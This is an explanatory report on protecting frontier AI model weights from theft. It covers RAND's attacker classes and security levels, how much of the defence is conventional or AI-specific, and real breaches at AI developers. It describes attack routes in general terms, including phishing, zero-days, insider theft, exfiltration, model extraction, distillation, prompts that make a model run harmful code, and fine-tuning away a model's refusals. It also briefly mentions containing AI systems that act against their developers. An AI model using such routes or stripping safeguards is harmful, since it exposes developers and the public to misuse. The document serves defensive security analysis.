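# How much of protecting frontier AI model weights is conventional security, and how much needs AI expertise

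## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and RAND's five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts a user's text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and they are stored in files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive.

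Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Customers send requests and get answers without access to the weight files. Criminals and governments have reasons to want those files. Whether protecting them requires ordinary security professionals or people who understand machine learning depends on who is trying to steal them and what it takes to stop each kind of thief.

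Much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. The study lists 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, sorts attackers into five classes, and describes five matching levels of defence.

### What a thief gets

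According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model, computing power and the model's architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the thief also needs some knowledge of machine learning, but that all of this is "fairly small potatoes" compared with the work of producing the weights.

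The half-cent figure understates what a thief with few resources would have to spend. A model of several terabytes will not run on a laptop, so the thief would have to own or rent enough specialised chips to hold it. That is a minor expense for a company or a government.

The developer's safeguards don't prevent misuse of a stolen model. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them, but it can't see what a thief does with a copy on other machines. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, but Nevo pointed out that a thief can remove those refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy.

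Frontier models are also expensive to develop. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using the model database of the research group Epoch AI, Poleg estimated in *The price of the frontier* that by July 2026 the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The final training run is only a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

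How much a thief saves by stealing a model depends on what it would otherwise cost to reproduce it. A rival who already knows which ideas work need not repeat every failed experiment, so the cost lies somewhere between that of the final training run and that of the whole development programme, both of which are very large.

Nevo argued that how long stolen weights stay useful depends on the thief's purpose. In a race for economic advantage, the lead they give shrinks because a better model usually follows within months, though the theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. A newer model makes no difference to someone who wants to do serious harm and has stolen a model capable of it.

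### Why weights rather than code or data

RAND focused on weights rather than an AI company's other secrets because weights bring together all the computing, data and improvements in method that went into the model. Weights are also easier to protect than the other secrets.

A model's architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building, and many researchers and engineers have to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights, by contrast, are bulky, and very few people need to read them in full. A researcher can test a model by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs, which does not require the ability to copy the weights.

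The large size of model weights helps defenders only if someone is monitoring network transfers. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is plenty of time to notice an unusual transfer. A developer also cannot simply keep the weights offline, because it earns money by using them to answer customers around the clock.

In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which RAND's earlier work had left out. Some of this knowledge can leak through an overheard phone call. They argue that it can be worth more than any single model, because whoever obtains it can apply it to successive generations of models. But it is worth little to anyone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a weight file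 gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability". A thief who studies stolen weights can also learn something about how the developer made them.

None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights, because there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download.

### Where the weights are

A developer's weights seldom stay in one place. RAND considered five settings in which they need protection:

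- **Training**, where the weights change constantly across a large cluster of chips.
- **Research**, where staff work on models that are already trained, for example by fine-tuning them.
- **Internal use**, where the company runs the model for its own purposes.
- **A public interface**, through which outsiders send requests. Some interfaces also let customers see the probabilities behind each answer, or fine-tune the model on data of their own.
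- **A customer's premises**, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines.

The same file is therefore exposed to different people depending on the setting. Nevo described security as roughly a weakest-link game. For example, if a company guards its main store very well but a researcher leaves a second copy on a badly protected server, a thief will go to the server.

### How a theft works

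An *attack vector* is one distinct way for an attacker to get closer to a target, such as guessing a password or bribing a technician. A real theft usually uses several in sequence. In an example from Nevo, the attacker sends an employee a message that runs hidden code on the employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, finds the weights, copies them and sends them out. The last step is *exfiltration*, moving data out of an organisation without permission. RAND counts a vector as successful if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, even if it would not be enough by itself.

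The hidden code in that example has to get past a browser or email program designed to block it. It often does this through a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about or hasn't yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to fix the flaw. Keeping software up to date doesn't help, because no update fixes the flaw yet. Honest researchers who find such flaws normally tell the vendor first and the public only after a repair, so an attacker has to find the flaw before they do. Large organisations can employ dozens of people to search for these flaws.

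An *insider* is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether for money, out of conviction or because they are being blackmailed. Insiders may know little about hacking, but their access already gets them past most of the barriers.

A zero-day or an insider may defeat any single barrier, so the usual response is *defence in depth*, which means using several barriers that each work even if the others fail. If a thief has one chance in ten of passing each of three barriers, the chance of passing all three is one in a thousand, provided that the barriers are independent. If they all run on the same flawed operating system, one zero-day may open them all. Nevo added that layering works well against an attacker with one or two zero-days and much less well against one with fifty or a hundred. That is presumably why RAND's requirement grows so quickly, from two independent layers of security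 at its third level to four at the fourth and eight at the fifth.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND ranks attackers by *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by *security level*, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop the attacker class with the same number, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it. The figures for people, time and money are rough upper limits for a single operation.

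| Attacker class | Effort | Typical attackers | Level | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; hackers who try the same trick on everyone | SL1 | A second proof of identity besides the password |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
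| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 | Hardware that caps how much data can leave the system |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | SL5 | Outside production use, weights kept on a network with no outside connection |

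Discussions of weight security often mention two of these measures. The restricted software at SL3 is a *permitted interface*, which lets people use the weights without letting them read the weights out. The cap at SL4 is an *output-rate limit*. Because the system can release data only slowly, releasing terabytes of weights would take a very long time.

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can fall into several. A capable criminal group operates at OC2 when it sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies, but may reach OC3 when it spends months on one company. Likewise, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. Nevo compared OC4 and OC5 to a country's army and its special forces. A claim to be "safe from state hackers" is therefore ambiguous without a stated class of operation.

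Money alone is also a poor guide to what the upper classes can do. An OC1 attacker starts with nothing, while an OC4 attacker starts with a vast stock of tools and state powers, including legal cover for its agents and the ability to intercept communications. An OC5 attacker has infrastructure and access built up over decades, and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND notes that once a state has paid to build such capabilities, using them against one more target costs far less.

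OC3 is an unusual class because it includes both a ten-person criminal team and a single disgruntled researcher. RAND grouped them because robust protection costs about the same for both and many of the defences overlap. Both are likely to be past the outer barrier already, the criminal team through a zero-day and the researcher through a staff badge. A company at SL2 has no particular protection against its own employees, and RAND considers them one of its biggest risks.

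RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. A system at SL1, SL2 or SL3 "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most operations by the attackers for that level. At SL5, one "could plausibly" claim that the system would do so, and in 2024 RAND judged that level out of reach for the time being. There is also less evidence about more capable attackers. Nevo said that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and understand them well, but that there is "huge uncertainty" at the upper end. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and disagreed in more basic ways about SL4 and SL5.

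So the levels are informed estimates. RAND did not write them as a standard that a company can formally pass, and it advises security teams to adapt them to their own circumstances. They have still become a common yardstick. For example, sources for a December 2026 Financial Times report on the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

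## What it means to say that the work is mostly conventional

RAND's levels set out how strong a defence should be, but not what kind of expert should build it. A common view is that the work is mostly *conventional security*, meaning a team would do it the same way if the protected file were a customer database or a jet engine design. People who say this can mean different things.

### Where the claim comes from

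In RAND's study, the claim that the work is mostly conventional is an aside to the reader. RAND writes that most "security experts will find a majority of the attack vectors we highlight familiar", and explains that it describes the "mundane" ones for people who know less about security. It adds that even some senior experts don't know about certain tools, especially those of well-funded states, or assume that such tools can't work. The remark is about how many vectors a professional would recognise, not how much damage each one does or how hard it is to stop.

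80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on careers meant to do good, turned the idea into career guidance. Its 2026 review, *AI security*, says the work "still resembles conventional infosec" (information security), with a similar mindset and methods, but also that it "requires novel approaches and techniques". The review covers more than theft, including how to contain AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. It leaves out jobs that amount to "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools", because they are much less neglected. Its two very different examples of weight theft are an employee copying files to a personal account and a side-channel attack, in which a spy infers secrets from the physical effects of computation, such as a chip's electricity use.

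In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tentatively suggested that people who already cared about catastrophic risks should train in security, for instance at Google or an intelligence agency. They had been looking for a security expert since February 2018 without success. Talented candidates had many attractive offers, and the job didn't match any standard role.

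Later interviews came closer to the claim that the work is mostly conventional. Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, gave three reasons why models are hard to protect, according to 80,000 Hours' notes on the conversation: the files are small, they have to sit on servers connected to the internet, and computer security is poor in general. The first reason is weaker now that the largest models fill terabytes, and the other two apply to most valuable data. In an interview collected in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called security a "relatively mature field" that people can learn elsewhere and then apply to AI. He saw room for research on new methods, but also for a lot of "blocking and tackling", meaning getting companies to do what everyone already knows they should.

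Other sources qualify the claim. In an earlier career review for 80,000 Hours, Bloomfield wrote that organisations working on major global problems face security challenges that are "in some ways" like anyone else's, except that states may target them specifically. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights found that the measures needed at lower security levels "align closely with industry best practices", but this does not settle whether the same is true at higher levels. The *AI Security Workstream* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, combines "established cybersecurity principles" with research on AI-specific measures, without specifying the proportion of each.

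### Three readings

"Mostly conventional" can mean at least three things:

- Most **kinds of attack** are familiar to security professionals.
- Most of the **risk** comes through familiar attacks.
- Most of the **working hours** spent on defence need no knowledge of AI.

RAND's remark is about kinds of attack, while Karnofsky's "blocking and tackling" is closer to a claim about working hours. The share of attack types that are conventional can differ from the share of working hours spent on conventional security, though the two are easy to confuse.

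Suppose a developer faces ten kinds of attack. Nine are familiar, such as phishing, bribery and burglary, and each has a 1% chance of leading to a theft in a given year. The tenth exploits a flaw in the software that runs the model, and it has an 11% chance. Of the developer's 20 security staff, 17 don't need to know anything about AI. The developer then hires 20 engineers who understand how the model runs. They rebuild and maintain the software, which reduces the chance of theft from the tenth kind of attack to 1%.

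| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of attack | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of the risk that comes through them | 45% | 90% |
| Staff who need no AI knowledge | 17 of 20 | 17 of 40 |

The list of attacks is the same before and after the repair, and most of them are conventional. Before the repair, most of the jobs are conventional too, but most of the risk is not. Afterwards, most of the risk is conventional, but most of the jobs need AI knowledge.

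The share of risk that is conventional depends on the defences already in place. If a company does conventional security well and neglects the rest, most of its remaining risk will be unconventional. Thieves will also try another route when they find one blocked.

It is also unclear whose hours to count. *We need non cybersecurity people too*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who run computer systems well make an enormous difference to security without being specialists in it. It says an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is likely to be safer than one with a security team and no other technical staff. At an AI developer, some of the other technical staff run the training clusters and know a good deal about machine learning. Counting their time would raise the AI share of the hours, even with no change to the security team.

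### Sorting the work

All these shares depend on what counts as AI work. Two questions are enough to classify most cases: would the attack exist if the file were not a model, and does the defence depend on how models work?

- **Conventional** work deals with attacks that would exist anyway, using defences that are the same whatever the file contains.
- **Adapted** work also deals with attacks that would exist anyway, and uses familiar methods, but their settings or design depend on facts about how developers build and use models.
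- **AI-specific** work deals with attacks that exist only because the target is a learned model, or uses defences that only machine-learning knowledge can supply.

The clearest AI-specific attacks go through the interface that customers use. In *model extraction*, an attacker works out actual weights from a model's answers. In *distillation*, the attacker trains another model on those answers to give it similar abilities. Extraction resembles older attacks, such as one RAND cites on COMP128-1, an algorithm that mobile networks used to authenticate phones. An attacker could recover its secret key by querying it repeatedly. A cryptographer would recognise the idea, but carrying it out on a language model takes knowledge of how the model computes its answers.

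Some defences against these attacks, such as limiting how many requests an account may send, are also used by ordinary websites. Setting such a limit counts as AI-specific work when its purpose is to prevent distillation, because whoever sets it has to judge how many answers someone would need to train a copy of the model.

A researcher at an AI company might type a password into a fake login page. The same attack works on targets that have no AI model. Bloomfield recounts that in 2016 Russian intelligence hackers used a fake password warning to get into the email of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. One good defence is a hardware security key, a small device that an employee needs in order to log in, and it works the same way at an AI company as at a bank. Preventing the phishing is therefore conventional security. Limiting what the thief can do with the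 researcher's account is conventional security adapted to AI, because someone has to work out which uses of the weights the researcher needs.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building machine-learning models, relies on many smaller packages written by other people. Attackers once replaced one of these packages in a prerelease version with a malicious one, which extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. RAND classifies this as an AI-specific attack, but describes the category as a variation on ordinary supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers. Applying the two questions leads to a different classification. The same attack works on any software that downloads packages, and the defences are to check where each package comes from and to install only approved versions. That work is conventional, or adapted if the approved list has to keep pace with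 what researchers need.

RAND gives such attacks the AI label because they may take less skill at finding flaws and "more ML expertise". But a defender may not need the same expertise as the attacker. RAND puts tampering with the model itself in the same category, and the label fits better there, because checking where a file came from may not reveal that its contents are bad.

Limiting outgoing data is a familiar precaution against the theft of any file, but the output-rate limit at RAND's fourth security level relies on the size of the weights. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to transfer, while a hundred megabytes of source code would take less than two minutes. Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's security team, said in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) that this makes code much harder to secure than weights.

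Setting the cap requires knowing how much data a model legitimately sends out, so this is adapted work. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They disagreed partly about how companies use models, and general security experience won't settle that question.

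Protecting a switched-off server from theft is conventional work, because guards, locks and encrypted disks protect a machine in much the same way whatever is on it. If a burglar takes the server but the key is stored elsewhere, the encrypted weights are useless. Encrypted disks are not enough if the burglar can get at a running server, because most systems have to decrypt data to compute with it. Protecting weights during use is adapted work, because it requires chips and software that suit the way models run.

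These cases show that the test works better for classifying tasks than incidents. One theft might begin with a phishing email, continue through a flaw in a machine-learning library and end with a large transfer over the network. Stopping it at the first step would take no knowledge of AI, but an attacker who is already inside, such as a dishonest employee, would skip that step.

### From the claim to hiring

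Karnofsky said that the biggest objection he hears to urging more people into security is that AI companies could just hire the best existing experts. Spelled out, the argument for hiring from the ordinary security profession has four premises:

1. Most attack routes are familiar to security professionals.
2. The familiar share of the routes is roughly their share of the risk and of the work.
3. Security professionals can defend the familiar routes without training in AI.
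4. People with security skills learn the necessary AI context faster than people with AI skills learn security.

The conclusion is that a developer should hire security professionals and let them learn about AI on the job.

Counting the familiar attacks in a published list is the obvious way to test whether most routes are familiar, but the totals depend on how finely the list divides them. RAND lists an armed break-in and a military takeover separately, for example, and another author might combine them. Lists also contain only the attacks that somebody has thought of, and RAND assumes that states have attacks that are not on its list. It would help to ask working security professionals which attacks on a list they recognise and which they have defended against.

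Breach records are evidence of whether routes track risk because they show which attacks thieves have used, but they leave out thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND's feasibility scores can't fill that gap because they estimate whether a single operation could carry out a given attack on an average technology company with basic defences, not how often anyone tries.

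A few AI-related routes may carry more than their share of the risk. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and said it was worse than other software. *The AI Security Landscape* (Lahav and Nevo, 2025) cites a critical flaw in Meta's Llama Stack that let people run malicious code on the server where the weights were stored. Evidence of how the work divides between conventional security and AI expertise would come from staffing records and budgets. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures to include at each security level than about which ones do most of the "heavy lifting", so a list of measures is a poor guide to where the effort should go.

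A developer could test whether security skills transfer by asking experienced professionals with no AI background to defend a copy of its systems against hired attackers. It would then need to examine why any defenses failed. In the discussion under Bloomfield's review, one participant described asking the security chief of a large technology company about the harm that a leak from an AI lab could do to the world. The chief recommended that labs buy cyber insurance. Knowing more about neural networks would not have improved that answer. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the two communities as "optimising for different threat models". If that is the main obstacle, the AI context that security professionals lack is mostly an understanding of who might want the weights and what they could do with them.

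80,000 Hours considers a basic understanding of AI systems helpful but "emphatically not required", and expects most people to find it easier to acquire than security skills. DasSarma similarly said that strong software engineers applying to Anthropic "can pick up the ML". These are the impressions of people who advise and recruit. Better evidence would compare how long people from each background take to learn to do the same job well, and the result probably varies with the job. An engineer can quickly learn where a company keeps its weights, but may take far longer to learn to judge whether a model's answers reveal too much. But the 80,000 Hours review also lists people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of machine learning among those in shortest supply.

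The argument also depends on the assumption that there are professionals to hire, which Karnofsky disputed. One security professional laughed when Karnofsky asked them to look out for candidates.

Even if all four premises are true, they support hiring *mostly* security professionals, not only security professionals. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. If nobody on a developer's security staff understands distillation, the developer may remain vulnerable to it however well the staff guard against other attacks.

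## Counting the attacks and defences in RAND's reports

The first premise of the argument for hiring ordinary security professionals is that they are familiar with most attack routes. RAND's 2024 study allows a first test of this, because it puts some of its 38 attack vectors in a separate AI-specific category. The defences it lists for each of the five security levels also give a rough idea of how much of the work needs knowledge of AI.

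### How the list came about

RAND collected possible attack vectors from published sources and from interviews with 32 experts. Twenty-two of them worked in security: six for the government, six in the security industry, eight at leading AI companies, and two as specialists in insider threats. The other ten were independent AI experts or held other senior posts at AI companies. A group with more AI researchers might have suggested more ways to attack a model, or split the known ones into more vectors.

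For each suggestion, RAND looked for a real case in which someone had used the method successfully. It also accepted methods without a public case if several experts testified to secret ones, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work. Several AI-specific methods were accepted on that last ground, so the list includes some AI attacks with no known successful use. RAND left out attacks on AI systems that are unlikely to help a thief get the weights, such as poisoning a model's training data, so a list of threats to AI systems in general would contain a larger share of AI-specific attacks.

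RAND then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector is for each of the five attacker classes. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. Even a 1 can matter if there are many attackers. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

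The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. Experts gave first estimates, commented on a draft of the scores, and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. RAND disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

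RAND used the scores to help decide which security level each defence belongs to. A defence goes to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Bribing or persuading an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so the programme against insider threats starts at SL3. Getting a trained agent hired scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. It is one of eight vectors that only OC4 and OC5 are likely to manage. RAND adjusted the levels after further talks with experts, so the scores alone don't determine them.

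### The share of AI-specific attacks

RAND sorts the vectors into nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the target has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Guessing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Building a secret weakness into an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
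| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the car park |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a supplier that has access to company data |
| Human intelligence (getting secrets through people) | 5 | Extortion |
| **Total** | **38** | |

The five AI-specific vectors are flaws in the ML stack (the software and chips used to train and run models), tampering with the ML supply chain, prompts that make a model run harmful code, model extraction, and distillation. They make up 13% of the list.

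That share depends on how the attack vectors are classified. RAND describes exploiting the ML stack as a subset of running unauthorised code, and tampering with the ML supply chain as a variation on ordinary supply chain attacks. Moving those two to the ordinary categories leaves three AI-specific vectors, or 8%. RAND also notes that some prompt attacks overlap with running unauthorised code. Moving prompt attacks too leaves only extraction and distillation, which work through the model's answers.

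A broader rule raises the total to eight by adding three vectors that, going by RAND's descriptions, involve something specific to AI development. Forgotten copies of the weights may be checkpoints, which are snapshots that developers save during training. Side-channel attacks may exploit the specialised chips that run models, and attacks on equipment suppliers may target the same chips.

A broader count adds every vector that an attacker could aim at machine-learning software or its settings. These are all four ways of running unauthorised code, the use of third-party code, and configuration errors, which bring the total to 14. This is about the broadest reasonable definition of an AI-related attack. A security engineer would recognise all six added vectors, though knowing the software would help in stopping them.

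| What counts as an AI attack | Vectors | Share of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Only attacks through the model's answers | 2 | 5% |
| RAND's five, minus the two it calls variants of ordinary attacks | 3 | 8% |
| RAND's five | 5 | 13% |
| The five, plus vectors that involve AI chips or training files | 8 | 21% |
| The eight, plus vectors that could exploit ML software or its settings | 14 | 37% |

Even under the broadest rule, 63% of the attacks on the list have no particular connection to AI. So the premise that most kinds of attack are familiar is well supported, at least for this list.

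### The same exercise for know-how

The July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same nine categories to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. Five of the 44 vectors it lists (11%) are AI-specific.

There are still five AI-specific vectors, as in 2024, but two are different. The list no longer includes tampering with the ML supply chain or distillation, which was presumably dropped because it copies what a model can do rather than how its developer built it. The two new vectors are poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later, and AI coding assistants that reveal code to employees who shouldn't see it.

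The labels have also changed. In 2024, RAND used the malicious package that reached PyTorch users as an example of an AI-specific attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same incident as an example of an ordinary supply chain attack. This inconsistency is a good reason not to read much into a difference between 11% and 13%.

The conventional vectors changed more. The four categories covering software flaws, passwords and access controls shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the three covering surveillance, physical access and people grew from 15 to 25. The new entries include looking over someone's shoulder, recording a meeting from outside the building, and drawing secrets out of a researcher in friendly conversation.

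Some of this growth comes from dividing attacks into finer categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that 38 of their vectors come from the earlier list and six are new, but only about 30 have a clear counterpart there. Seduction, for instance, is now a separate vector, whereas in 2024 RAND mentioned it only briefly, in its introduction to human intelligence.

The 20 participants in the 2026 study considered human intelligence the most serious threat. They were especially worried about employees who give something away by accident, in a conference talk or a casual conversation. They also rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These attacks succeed mostly because the defender has made a mistake. The panel's makeup may have influenced the result, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list three participants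 as specialists in human intelligence and only two in AI research or AI safety, but there are also good reasons to expect it.

Know-how is harder to guard than weights because, like a model's architecture, it can fit in someone's head and many employees need it. It may also appear in code, chat messages and slides, or on whiteboards. Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique by watching how a product behaves. A researcher who moves to a competitor takes the knowledge with them, perhaps without realising that any of it is secret.

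This makes very simple methods worthwhile. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers tried to get sensitive information just by looking around offices at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. An attacker couldn't copy terabytes of weights this way, but might see a password that helps with a later step.

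The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the secrets so that few people know all of them. At the lower levels, this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The higher levels add formal compartments, soundproof rooms, travel restrictions and, at the top level, living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' summary tables list 108 measures that are new or substantially changed from the measures for protecting weights. Only about five of them concern AI models or AI tools, such as a ban on coding assistants that run outside the company's own machines.

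A developer that wants to protect its know-how needs these measures as well as those for its weights, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. Protecting know-how too therefore increases the conventional share of the work.

### Counting the defences

RAND's 2024 study lists 164 measures in its overview of the defences at each security level, not counting lines that only repeat the requirement to meet all lower levels.

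Seven of these fall under the heading "AI Model Resilience". They include training a model on examples of known attacks, limiting how many answers one account can request, and making small random changes to the answers. RAND calls these measures less reliable than most of the others and expects its advice on them to change quickly. It left out some other ideas because there was little evidence that they worked.

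An eighth measure belongs with them. At SL3, RAND wants the developer to detect and block suspicious requests to the model, including distillation attempts. RAND lists this under monitoring, but the people doing it have to know what a distillation attempt looks like.

That leaves 156 measures to sort into conventional and adapted. Here, a measure counts as adapted if the people carrying it out need to know how models are trained, stored or run, not just which files contain the weights. By this rule, locking the data centre is conventional and limiting outgoing data is adapted.

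| Level | Measures | Conventional | Adapted | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| SL2 | 40 | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| SL3 | 40 | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| SL4 | 41 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| SL5 | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **164** | **143 (87%)** | **13 (8%)** | **8 (5%)** |

These are the 13 adapted measures:

- **SL1:** following security news, with extra attention to AI sources.
- **SL3:** permitted interfaces to the weights; simple, well-tested code for any program that reads them; no way around the limits and monitoring; rules about who may use which interface; and automatic detection of unusual traffic.
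- **SL4:** the output-rate limit; chips that protect the weights during computation; special hardware for outside connections; alerts for any traffic that doesn't match a known use; a strict list of approved software, which popular ML platforms would probably fail to get onto; and research into attacks on the interfaces.
- **SL5:** extreme isolation of the weights, which for models in everyday use calls for a new kind of secure hardware.

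Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the table counts SL3's penetration tests, in which friendly hackers attack the company's systems, as conventional. RAND wants the testers to pay special attention to the interface to the weights, so a tester who understands models would probably do better. But moving ten such borderline cases out of the conventional column would still leave 81% there.

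The conventional share is about 95% at SL1 and SL2 and 80% at SL3 and SL4. It rises to 88% at SL5, where the additions are mostly measures such as armed guards, bodyguards for executives and stricter rules for suppliers. Defending against stronger attackers therefore takes both more AI expertise and conventional security of a kind that few companies have ever needed.

The measures that need AI expertise are concentrated among those that protect the weights directly. From SL3 upwards, RAND lists 39 measures under "Weight Security", and 11 of them need knowledge of models. Another 54 measures at those levels cover the rest of the company, such as its staff, laptops, offices and suppliers, and only two of them need that knowledge. A developer could therefore leave most of its company-wide security to people who know nothing about AI, but it would need AI expertise to design the systems that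 hold the weights.

### Why the totals say little about risk or effort

A count treats every measure as equal. Locking idle screens counts as one measure, and so does isolating the weights at SL5, which may require hardware that RAND could not find anywhere in 2024. Some measures also appear more than once. Installing software updates quickly appears at SL1, SL2 and SL3, with a shorter deadline each time. "Zero trust", the principle that users and devices should not be trusted just because they are already inside a network, appears at four levels. Conventional security also has well-established standards that are easy to divide into steps, which adds to its count.

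The attack vectors also vary in breadth. RAND divides attacks on ordinary software into four vectors: flaws with a patch, flaws without a full patch, individual zero-days, and access to zero-days in large numbers. It counts flaws in the ML stack as one vector, although they could be divided in the same way. Dividing them would increase the AI-specific vectors from five to eight and the total to 41, raising the AI share from 13% to 20% without adding any new attacks. RAND says that it divided the vectors into categories mainly to make the list readable, so it did not intend the proportions to be very meaningful.

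The list also mixes complete thefts with single steps. A guessed password may get an attacker onto one computer, with several barriers still to pass. Distillation can succeed entirely through the interface that customers use, so the attacker avoids the guards, locked servers and background checks. RAND also says that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights. A developer that has dealt with 37 of the 38 vectors may therefore still lose its model through the remaining one.

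Even RAND's experts were unsure how likely that is for the AI-specific vectors. They largely agreed about attacks on software, passwords and access controls. They disagreed more about attacks through spies, burglars and suppliers, which academics study less and fewer attackers use. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were, then or in the future. Opinions on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

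There were few real cases to learn from, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still described them as scarce in 2026. RAND warns against taking comfort from this, because a young field has probably had less time to find and fix its weaknesses. Extraction is one of the 38 vectors. It could account for a large part of the risk to a developer with good conventional security if the experts who thought it was easy are right, but it accounts for almost none if the others are.

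## How AI developers have been breached and leaked from so far

The second premise of the hiring argument is that familiar attack routes account for roughly the same share of the risk as they do of all attack routes. Real breaches give some evidence on whether this is true.

The table covers nine public cases in which someone took, accessed or allegedly tried to get an AI developer's weights, code, internal messages or technical secrets. Outside security researchers carried out two of them as tests and reported their findings to the company. The last column applies the two questions from the sorting test to each case.

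| Date | Developer | Route | What got out | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From May 2022 | Google | An engineer uploaded files to a personal account | Designs for AI chips and data-centre systems | Conventional |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | A break-in to its code repositories | Source code and weights of image models | Conventional |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Not public | Staff discussions of model design | Probably conventional |
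| March 2023 | Meta | Apparently an approved recipient passed on the files | Weights of LLaMA | Adapted |
| From November 2023 | Microsoft | A guessed password on an old test account | Executives' email, later some source code | Conventional |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A customer's employee posted the files | Weights of an older model | Adapted |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Outdated forum software and a login flaw (researchers' test) | Access to internal code | Conventional |
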